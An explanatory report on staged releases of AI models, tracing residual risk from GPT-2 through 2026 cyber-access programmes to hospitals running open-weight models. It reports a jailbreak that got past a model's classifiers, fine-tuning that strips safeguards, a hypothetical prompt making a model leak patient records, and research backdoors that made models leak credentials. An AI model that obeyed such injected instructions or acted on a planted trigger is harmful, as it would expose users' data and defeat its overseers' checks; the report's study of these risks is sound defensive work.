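# How staged releases of AI models pass residual risk downstream

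## What are staged release and residual risk?

Staged release is the practice of opening access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model step by step, by user group, capability or form of access. A developer might first use a new model only inside the company, then give access to a few vetted partners, then sell access to the public, and in some cases finally publish the model for anyone to download. Some risk remains despite the developer's tests, safeguards and access limits, and this is called residual risk. It often falls on parties that had no part in the release decision, such as companies that build products on the model, or other providers whose models serve users the developer turned away.

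### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Copying the file costs almost nothing, even though developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, so most of what a developer can control after release depends on where the file is kept.

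Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Users type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the answers. With open weights, the developer puts the weights online, and anyone may download, run and modify them. "Open-weight" is more accurate than "open source", which people often call such models, because most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

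### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release fits this list a little awkwardly because it is more a path through the other levels than a level of its own. The table shows what a developer can still do at each step along such a path.

| Step | Monitoring | Refusal | Patching | Withdrawal |
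|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Full | Full | Immediate | Immediate |
| Vetted partners, hosted | Full, over a few users | By partner and by request | Immediate, for every partner | Immediate |
| Public, hosted | Every account, at far larger scale | By account and by request | Immediate, for every user | Immediate |
| Vetted partners who hold a copy | Only what partners report | Only before the file changes hands | Only if the partner installs the new version | By contract, with no technical means |
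| Published weights | None | Only refusals trained into the model, which users can remove | Only if users choose to install the new version | None |

Internal use gives the developer full control over the model but very little outside information, because only its own staff can study it. Sharing the model with vetted partners lets a few outsiders study it too. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, point out that while a hosted model has only a few deployers (organisations that use someone else's model in their own product or work), its developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. But partners can give others access by sharing screens and passwords, as Solaiman notes, and a partner who holds the weights can pass them on. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion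 in 2022 with hosted access and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

A developer that opens its hosted model to the public keeps the same controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these as monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. But the developer now has to apply them to strangers, so it needs a gate, meaning a rule or check that decides which people, organisations or requests the model will serve. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this can override the model's safeguards.

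A developer can always release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo the release, because it loses control of each copy that someone downloads. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model, strip out its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an autonomous agent and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Platforms that host the files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues observe that a motivated person will still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

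Running a published model takes hardware and skill. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about $200,000 of hardware at early-2025 prices, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. Most people therefore cannot run the largest models on their own machines, but anyone who can rent computing time can still run them. Skill is also a weaker barrier than it looks, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered version. As Tse and colleagues point out, ordinary users then need only download it.

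### From GPT-2 to structured access

The term "staged release" entered AI with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company was withholding it for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI instead published a version with 124 million parameters. In May it released a 355-million version and adopted the phrase "staged release", and in August it released a 774-million version. *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (The Next Web, 2019) confirms that the full weights came out on 5 November, which was 264 days after the announcement.

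OpenAI released GPT-2 in order of size because larger models wrote more coherent text. It could study the smaller ones in public use and apply the findings to the decision about the next size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four research institutions meanwhile worked with the larger versions, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. In a survey by the Cornell partners, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to generate extremist propaganda.

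OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse at the end of the nine months. This does little to show that staging worked, because a model this weak might have attracted little misuse anyway, and OpenAI admitted that it could not see every threat. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one. MIT Technology Review reported that researchers at the time were divided over whether staging was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

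OpenAI published the model's weights at every public stage of GPT-2's release, so it could not take any of them back. With its successor, GPT-3, the company kept the weights and let approved users reach the model through an API. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and set out the theory behind it. Structured access means a controlled interaction between user and model, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls, and without them even careful vetting of users does little to prevent misuse.

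Shevlane's argument starts from the observation that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Sharing only some of the information is a problem for developers because no partial disclosure allows only good uses. Microsoft researchers tried partial disclosure with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They were worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the rest could not run it at all. Hosting avoids this problem by letting people use the model without giving them a copy, much as a laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen each order without handing over the printer.

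Since then, developers have mostly staged releases by widening the group of users, and less often by releasing larger versions of a model. Some still end with open weights, and they move much faster than OpenAI did in 2019. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, gave it first to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released.

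### What a stage is for

Developers tend to give several reasons for a staged release, and considering each one separately helps because a stage can achieve one aim and fail at another.

One aim of staged release is to learn about the model. Testers inside a company cannot think of everything that outsiders will try, and a small group of outside users may find a dangerous capability or a broken safeguard while the developer can still fix it. This works even if the same capability is available elsewhere, but the developer must be willing to change its plans based on what it finds.

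A stage can also give defenders time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets the GPT-2 release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. This time matters most for dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both protection and harm. A model that finds software flaws can help owners repair them and intruders exploit them, so several developers in 2026 gave such models to selected defenders first. Shevlane adds that AI is also dual-use in that even a system built only for beneficial purposes can become harmful when somebody modifies it. The extra time helps only if defenders use it, and only until attackers obtain a substitute, meaning another model or route that offers roughly the capability withheld.

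A developer may also stage a release to limit who can misuse the model. This depends on restricting access, and timing matters little. A developer that serves only vetted hospitals and banks may reduce misuse of its own model for as long as it keeps the restriction in place. If it later publishes the weights, that protection ends, but the lessons from testing and the repairs that defenders made in the meantime remain. GPT-2 fits this pattern fairly well. OpenAI learned something about its model from the staged release, but the stages could hardly keep the capability from people able to train a copy.

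### Residual risk and its two routes

Gipiškis and colleagues, following European Union law, define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Residual risk is what remains after the developer has applied its own safeguards, and its size depends heavily on the form of release. For a hosted model, it comes largely from harmful uses that refusals and monitoring fail to stop. For an open-weight model, the developer's remaining protection is whatever it trained into the weights, so the residual risk depends on how well that protection holds up when others retrain the model. That protection often holds up poorly. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it, and they conclude that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

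This risk reaches other parties in two ways. In *handover*, the developer passes risk and control duties along the supply chain to the deployer. In *displacement*, refused people or requests move to another model or provider.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a small security firm builds it into a product that scans customers' code. The developer cannot see what those customers ask for, or cut off one who uses the scanner on someone else's systems. If researchers find a prompt that defeats the model's refusals, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make the firm install it. Handover here means that only the firm can monitor use, refuse requests, patch the product or withdraw it.

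Meanwhile, a man with no connection to the firm asks a hosted provider for code that exploits a known flaw. The provider refuses, and after several more attempts it closes his account. He downloads the same open-weight model, rents some computing time and gets his code that evening. His move from the hosted service to the open-weight model is an example of displacement. The provider can accurately record a refusal, but the man still has the code and now works without monitoring. He was a doubtful case because the provider could not tell whether he was a criminal or was testing his own employer's servers.

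The firm chose to take on the model and can find out what duties come with it, but nobody agreed to take on the man. People who bother to move may also be riskier on average than those who stay, a possibility related to what insurers call adverse selection. How many refused users move is an empirical question. Gipiškis and colleagues note that if a single developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious actors can use it in place of the restricted ones, but they do not measure how often this happens.

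A company that builds a product on a hosted model also takes over some duties, even without access to the weights, because it knows its customers and the product's purpose better than the model's developer does. It takes over fewer duties than it would with an open-weight model, since the host can still repair the model for everyone or cut off access.

Displacement also bears on how developers justify a release. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If the man in the example could have found equivalent help in five other places, the model he downloaded added little risk, and its developer can fairly argue this. But the argument requires a proper comparison with those alternatives, and Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not make one systematically. Judging each release by its marginal risk also misses how small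 increases compound, as Bengio and colleagues describe. If each of ten successive releases raises the total risk by 5 percent over the previous level, every developer can call its own contribution modest, but the total ends up about 63 percent higher than at the start.

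## How do developers decide who gets a restricted model?

A developer that restricts access to a powerful model may refuse someone who has a legitimate use or admit someone who will do harm. Stricter access rules reduce harmful admissions but cause more wrongful refusals, so a developer that wants fewer of both needs better evidence about who is asking and why. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI looked for this evidence by approving organisations, verifying individual accounts and checking single requests. Most of these checks concerned dual-use abilities in cybersecurity.

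### Invitations and identity checks

Anthropic began by choosing which organisations could use its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model, announced on 7 April 2026, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic had no plans to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

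*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes Glasswing as invite-only, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Members used the hosted model to scan their own code and open-source code for flaws. They could also use it for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

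On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries the original group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion identifies the organisations that most need protection, but it is weaker evidence that nobody inside them will misuse the model, which is presumably why new members also had to meet security requirements. It also favours large organisations, though a small volunteer project can qualify if enough other software depends on its code.

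OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented the programme it launched in February as a pilot for defensive work. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals on security tasks, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added tiers, and users in the highest ones could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group. The two companies saw similar risks, but OpenAI chose to check more people rather than limit access to a small group like Anthropic's.

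### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members, and Anthropic said they differed only in their safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

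Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without such cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists a version that kept the cyber safeguards but removed the biology and chemistry ones. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all use of both models so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

This split reduced what outsiders lost. In April, a security engineer whose employer was not in Glasswing could not use the new model at all. From June, the same engineer could use Fable 5 for most work, except when a request looked like hacking. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and admitted that some of the requests that triggered them were harmless. But an average over all users is a poor guide to how often the safeguards affect penetration testers or biologists, who may trigger them many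 times a day.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later models. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same division between a public model and one restricted to approved users, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that division for the version released in November.

### The US government joins in

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. CyberScoop called the order "scaled-back". Fortune (2026) reported that the order directed agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before a wider release. The administration had until August to establish a classified process for deciding which models had advanced cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

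The government intervened well before that date. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to disable the models for every customer to comply, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

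The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had only led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. However, most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

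On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access to a set of American organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which became available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, computing power for testing them, and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

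OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. About 20 companies received the model on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* calls them trusted partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government". But according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer, which would give the government a larger role than OpenAI's wording suggests.

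The partners could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, but safeguards still blocked or delayed some requests. OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could get their work done. Unlike the Fable 5 safeguards, this restriction excluded nearly everyone for every purpose, and it applied to the cheapest version of the model as well as the strongest. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI soon widened the preview to other countries and then opened the model to the public on 9 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* adds that the Commerce Department approved the launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, although there was no binding standard for such a decision.

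### Applying for access now

Both companies have since moved towards programmes with published tiers. OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers on 6 October. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's current rules. "Red teaming" in these rules means simulating an attacker to test defences.

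| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | What the company considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Identity or business registration, type of work, login security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | The above, plus proof of security work and stricter security controls |
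| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to run such tests and a need that Red Team Access cannot meet; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Identity, risk, intended use, ability to strengthen security more widely |
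| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled research on flaws | The same factors, with separate approval for the model GPT-6 Cyber |

Every Anthropic access tier includes Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for a kind of model that Anthropic reserved for about 50 organisations in April. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but it is currently missing the Red Team target because of high demand. Specialized Access, to which Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members, has no target.

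OpenAI is stricter with its newest models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, only Daybreak Red reduces the standard safeguards, so users with just Daybreak Blue still get them. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations. It began the release of GPT-6 Astra, which reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own risk framework, with these vetted participants. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, the wait frustrated other users, and Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

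Anthropic has also widened access without approving more people to use the model directly. From August, customers of its Claude Security product could have Mythos 5 scan their code, and Anthropic began working with security companies to put the model inside their products. Customers receive a finished result, such as a suggested patch, but cannot give Mythos 5 their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this greatly lowers the risk, because most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model. Under this arrangement, Anthropic also needs to know less about each customer.

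Anthropic and OpenAI limit approved users to internal work by default. Anthropic separately approves firms that do security work for clients, if the firms' own staff operate the model and review what the client receives. It does not yet accept applications for products whose customers could prompt the model themselves. OpenAI sends firms planning such products to a separate partner programme.

Access for biology has opened more slowly. In August, Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug-development questions, and Anthropic was enrolling the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and weighs their governance,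 biosafety and security controls. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, though a purchase does not guarantee approval.

### What the gatekeeper can know

Organisations are the easiest applicants to check because they leave public records. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show Anthropic an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A company with its own testing team can offer a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report, along with evidence of the team's work. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles.

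These records are evidence that an organisation exists and knows its trade, but not of what each employee will do. A thief who steals an approved employee's login also gets the employer's access. To limit these risks, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and strong login security for its higher tiers. Wrongful refusals mostly affect organisations with short records. A small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers, so a competent one that opened six months ago cannot qualify.

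Developers have less information about individual accounts. Anthropic may ask for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which establish a person's identity but not their intentions. A criminal with a clean record can pass, and an honest researcher who publishes under a pseudonym may prefer not to apply. Behaviour after admission is probably better evidence of intent. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across many conversations, because a pattern can distinguish persistent abuse from security work that looks suspicious in a single exchange. This review requires stored data, and a new account has no history. Someone who steals an account also gets the benefit of its owner's good history, which helps explain why OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) required individual members to use hardware security keys from September.

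When a rule depends on information that accounts do not contain, a developer may refuse everyone. After the 12 June order, Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it refused access to all users, including every American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

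A check on a single request can use only the request's wording and the surrounding conversation. Anthropic handles doubtful cases using what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

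The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may only unlock a request that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Officials treated the Amazon technique as a failure of the gate, but Anthropic classed it as minor and thought the margin had worked as intended. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

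If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one security request in a thousand is malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99 percent of malicious requests and 5 percent of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 990 malicious ones and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98 percent of the blocked requests are legitimate. Ten malicious requests still get through. A developer could reduce the wrongful refusals by relaxing the classifier for people it has already verified, which is the main purpose of the trusted-access programmes.

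Approval does not always give defenders much more help. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for users with Daybreak Blue, the lower level of approval. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which required Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Daybreak Blue removed the external checks around Sol, but the model had also learned in training to refuse these requests.

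### Who picks the winners?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It is easy to see why the title calls Anthropic a kingmaker. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, which early access could help them improve before smaller rivals can. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for choosing all of these companies, but it still decided who got a valuable tool first.

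Anthropic replies that many members maintain software that other organisations depend on, so their fixes protect people who never use the model. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and announced another $35 million in credits for open-source work in August. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind. OpenAI stresses how many defenders it admits. After attacks on US water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help.

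These are reasonable answers to the worry that only large companies will be safe, though how much protection the head start gave is a separate question. They address the worry about competition less well, because a rival security firm gains little from free credits for open-source projects. The newer tiers have made entry fairer at the lower levels, where individuals can apply and the rules are public, but the original choices still affect who gets the highest levels of access. A power company that joined Glasswing in June moves to Specialized Access, while Anthropic advises that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators that apply now.

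The same objection applies to officials when a model needs government approval. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, and said it should not become the long-term default. It cooperated because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a broad release. When Mythos 5 returned in June, some American organisations regained access while Glasswing's foreign members waited. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Fox Business reported that the administration presented its actions as a way to ensure new models meet national security standards.

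The companies' own choices are not much more constrained. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's risk framework sets limits based on what a model can do and does not govern who gets access. Applicants can read the eligibility rules, but meeting Anthropic's evidence requirements does not guarantee approval. OpenAI weighs broad factors, such as an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and can use its public models in the meantime.

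## What do downstream deployers have to take over?

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model gets none of the vetting, blocking and monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their hosted models. It first has to check that the downloaded file is the one the developer published. It then has to filter requests, watch for misuse, control who logs in, install fixes and handle incidents itself. It may also lack legal protection that a hosted provider would offer.

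More organisations are choosing to do this work. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models, and its coding costs fell by 90 percent.

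Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for such organisations in October 2026, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which Scovetta (2026) introduced on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance names 30 types of risk in five groups, which cover bias, data protection, cybersecurity, the content a model produces and the way people interact with it. The two companies think open and closed models share many of the same risks and differ mainly in who supplies the controls. Both benefit commercially when businesses feel able to run open models, especially NVIDIA, which sells the processors and publishes its own Nemotron models. But they are frank about the extra work, and *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the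 law firm Cooley, lists much the same tasks.

### One hospital, two options

A hypothetical hospital wants a model to summarise patient notes and answer staff questions about them. It can send the notes to a hosted model through an API, or download an open-weight model and run it in its own data centre. The second option keeps patient records on the hospital's systems, which Cooley considers a meaningful benefit for organisations with regulated data. The table shows who would do each safety task.

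| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model the hospital runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filtering | The provider runs general filters, and the hospital adds clinical rules | The hospital chooses, installs and adjusts every filter |
| Misuse monitoring | The provider looks for abuse across all its customers, and the hospital watches its own staff | The hospital alone keeps and reviews the logs |
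| Identity checks | The provider checks the hospital, and the hospital checks its staff | Nobody checks the hospital, which still checks its staff |
| Patching | The provider updates the model for everyone | The hospital finds, tests and installs each new version |
| Incident response | The provider can investigate, block an account or withdraw the model | The hospital investigates and shuts down its own copy |
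| Proof of the original file | The provider keeps the file and answers for it | The hospital checks the file's signature and history |

In an intermediate option, which Cooley calls managed inference, another company runs the open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it. The hospital can then buy security controls and support, but it has to send its data to that company and check how well the company does the work.

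### Filters, logs and logins

Open-weight models often come without the separate filters that a hosted provider runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that some developers publish content filters alongside the weights. A deployer, such as a hospital, still has to install these filters and keep them running.

Filters that suit the general public may not suit a hospital. A pharmacist who asks what dose of an opioid would stop a patient's breathing is probably trying to prevent an overdose. A filter that blocks the question makes the tool useless to the pharmacist, but one that allows every question about lethal doses might help somebody harm a patient. The hospital therefore needs to test its filters on pairs of similar requests, one legitimate and one dangerous. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes such tests, using the example of a defence analyst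 on a network with no outside connection. The analyst may ask for a summary of reports on a chemical plant accident or for a way to cause one, and only the model itself can tell the two requests apart.

Scale AI's results also show that an ordinary setting can affect safety. The company gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning extra safety training, then tested it on 500 dangerous prompts. The model's risk score, where lower is better, was 15.3 when it reasoned in writing before answering ("thinking on") and 38.1 when it did not. In a separate test, Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86 percent of the time with thinking on and 37 percent with it off. A hospital might turn thinking off to get faster summaries without realising that the model would then be less likely to mention a missing allergy record. These results cover one model and come from one company, which works with NVIDIA, so the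 hospital would need to repeat the comparison on its own notes.

The provider and the hospital each have an advantage in monitoring. A hosted provider sees many customers at once and may notice a new jailbreak on its first day of use, while the hospital sees only its own logs. But the hospital knows that a billing clerk has no reason to ask about psychiatric notes, which a provider is unlikely to know. A hospital that runs its own model keeps this advantage but loses the provider's wider view. To compensate, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for newly reported vulnerabilities, new misuse techniques, new variants of the model and changes to the sites that distribute it. This is regular work for a security team, and a small hospital may not have anyone to do it.

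Identity checks change less. With either model, the hospital has to link each request to a staff member and make sure the tool shows people only the records they are allowed to see. A hosted provider adds a check on the hospital itself, such as the business registration that Anthropic asks for. That check protects the public from fraudulent customers but does little for the hospital's patients.

### Patches and incidents

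Control over updates is one of the main reasons to run an open-weight model. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion article, points out that a provider's update can change a model's output after a business has tested it on hundreds of internal cases, forcing the business to test again. A business that runs its own copy decides when to change versions.

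But a fixed version also keeps its flaws. Suppose researchers publish a prompt that makes the model ignore its instructions and reveal other patients' details. A hosted provider could adjust its filters the same afternoon and retrain the model later. The hospital would have to hear about the prompt, then block it in its own filter and limit how many records the model can open at once. If the developer releases corrected weights, the hospital has to repeat any fine-tuning it did on the old version and test the new one on its own notes before installing it.

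Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to keep several layers of controls they can update quickly, including filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, because new weights may arrive long after a new threat. They also warn that attackers may act on published information about flaws. A warning therefore helps the hospital only if someone there reads it and can respond quickly.

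If a hosted model causes harm, its provider can help investigate, suspend the account involved and protect its other customers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see the hospital's copy and may owe the hospital no support. The hospital can still switch its copy off at once, provided staff can go back to reading the notes themselves. To find out what went wrong, it needs a record of the model version, settings and filters in use at the time.

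### Is it the original file?

An organisation that downloads a model has to consider whether the file is genuine, which a hosted customer rarely has to do, because somebody may have altered the file and uploaded it again. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out what the file is before testing what it does. The best evidence is a cryptographic signature. The developer computes it from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one number in the file has changed. NVIDIA signs the models in its packaged NIM service this way. Under the October guidance, organisations should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

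Testing cannot replace this check, because a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) may never appear in a test. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the trigger appeared while the altered model was running in OpenAI's coding tool, the model leaked the project's login credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. The researchers planted both backdoors themselves, so the experiments show that such attacks are feasible and cheap but not that they are common.

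The file format can be dangerous too. Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run hidden code as soon as they are opened. F5 Labs warns that a scan by the hosting site does not guarantee that a file is safe. The hospital should avoid Pickle files where it can and open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine. It also has to protect the file after the download. RAND recommends isolated storage and regular vulnerability scans for systems that hold weights. The main threats are tampering and theft of a version that the hospital has fine-tuned on patient records, since theft of a model that anyone can download hardly matters.

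A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the signer published. It doesn't show which data or other models the developer used to build it. Cisco uses the term "provenance entanglement" for models whose ancestry crosses companies and countries. Its example is NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Public documentation shows that some Nemotron releases started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. A hospital that bans Chinese models could therefore break its own rule by downloading a model from an American company.

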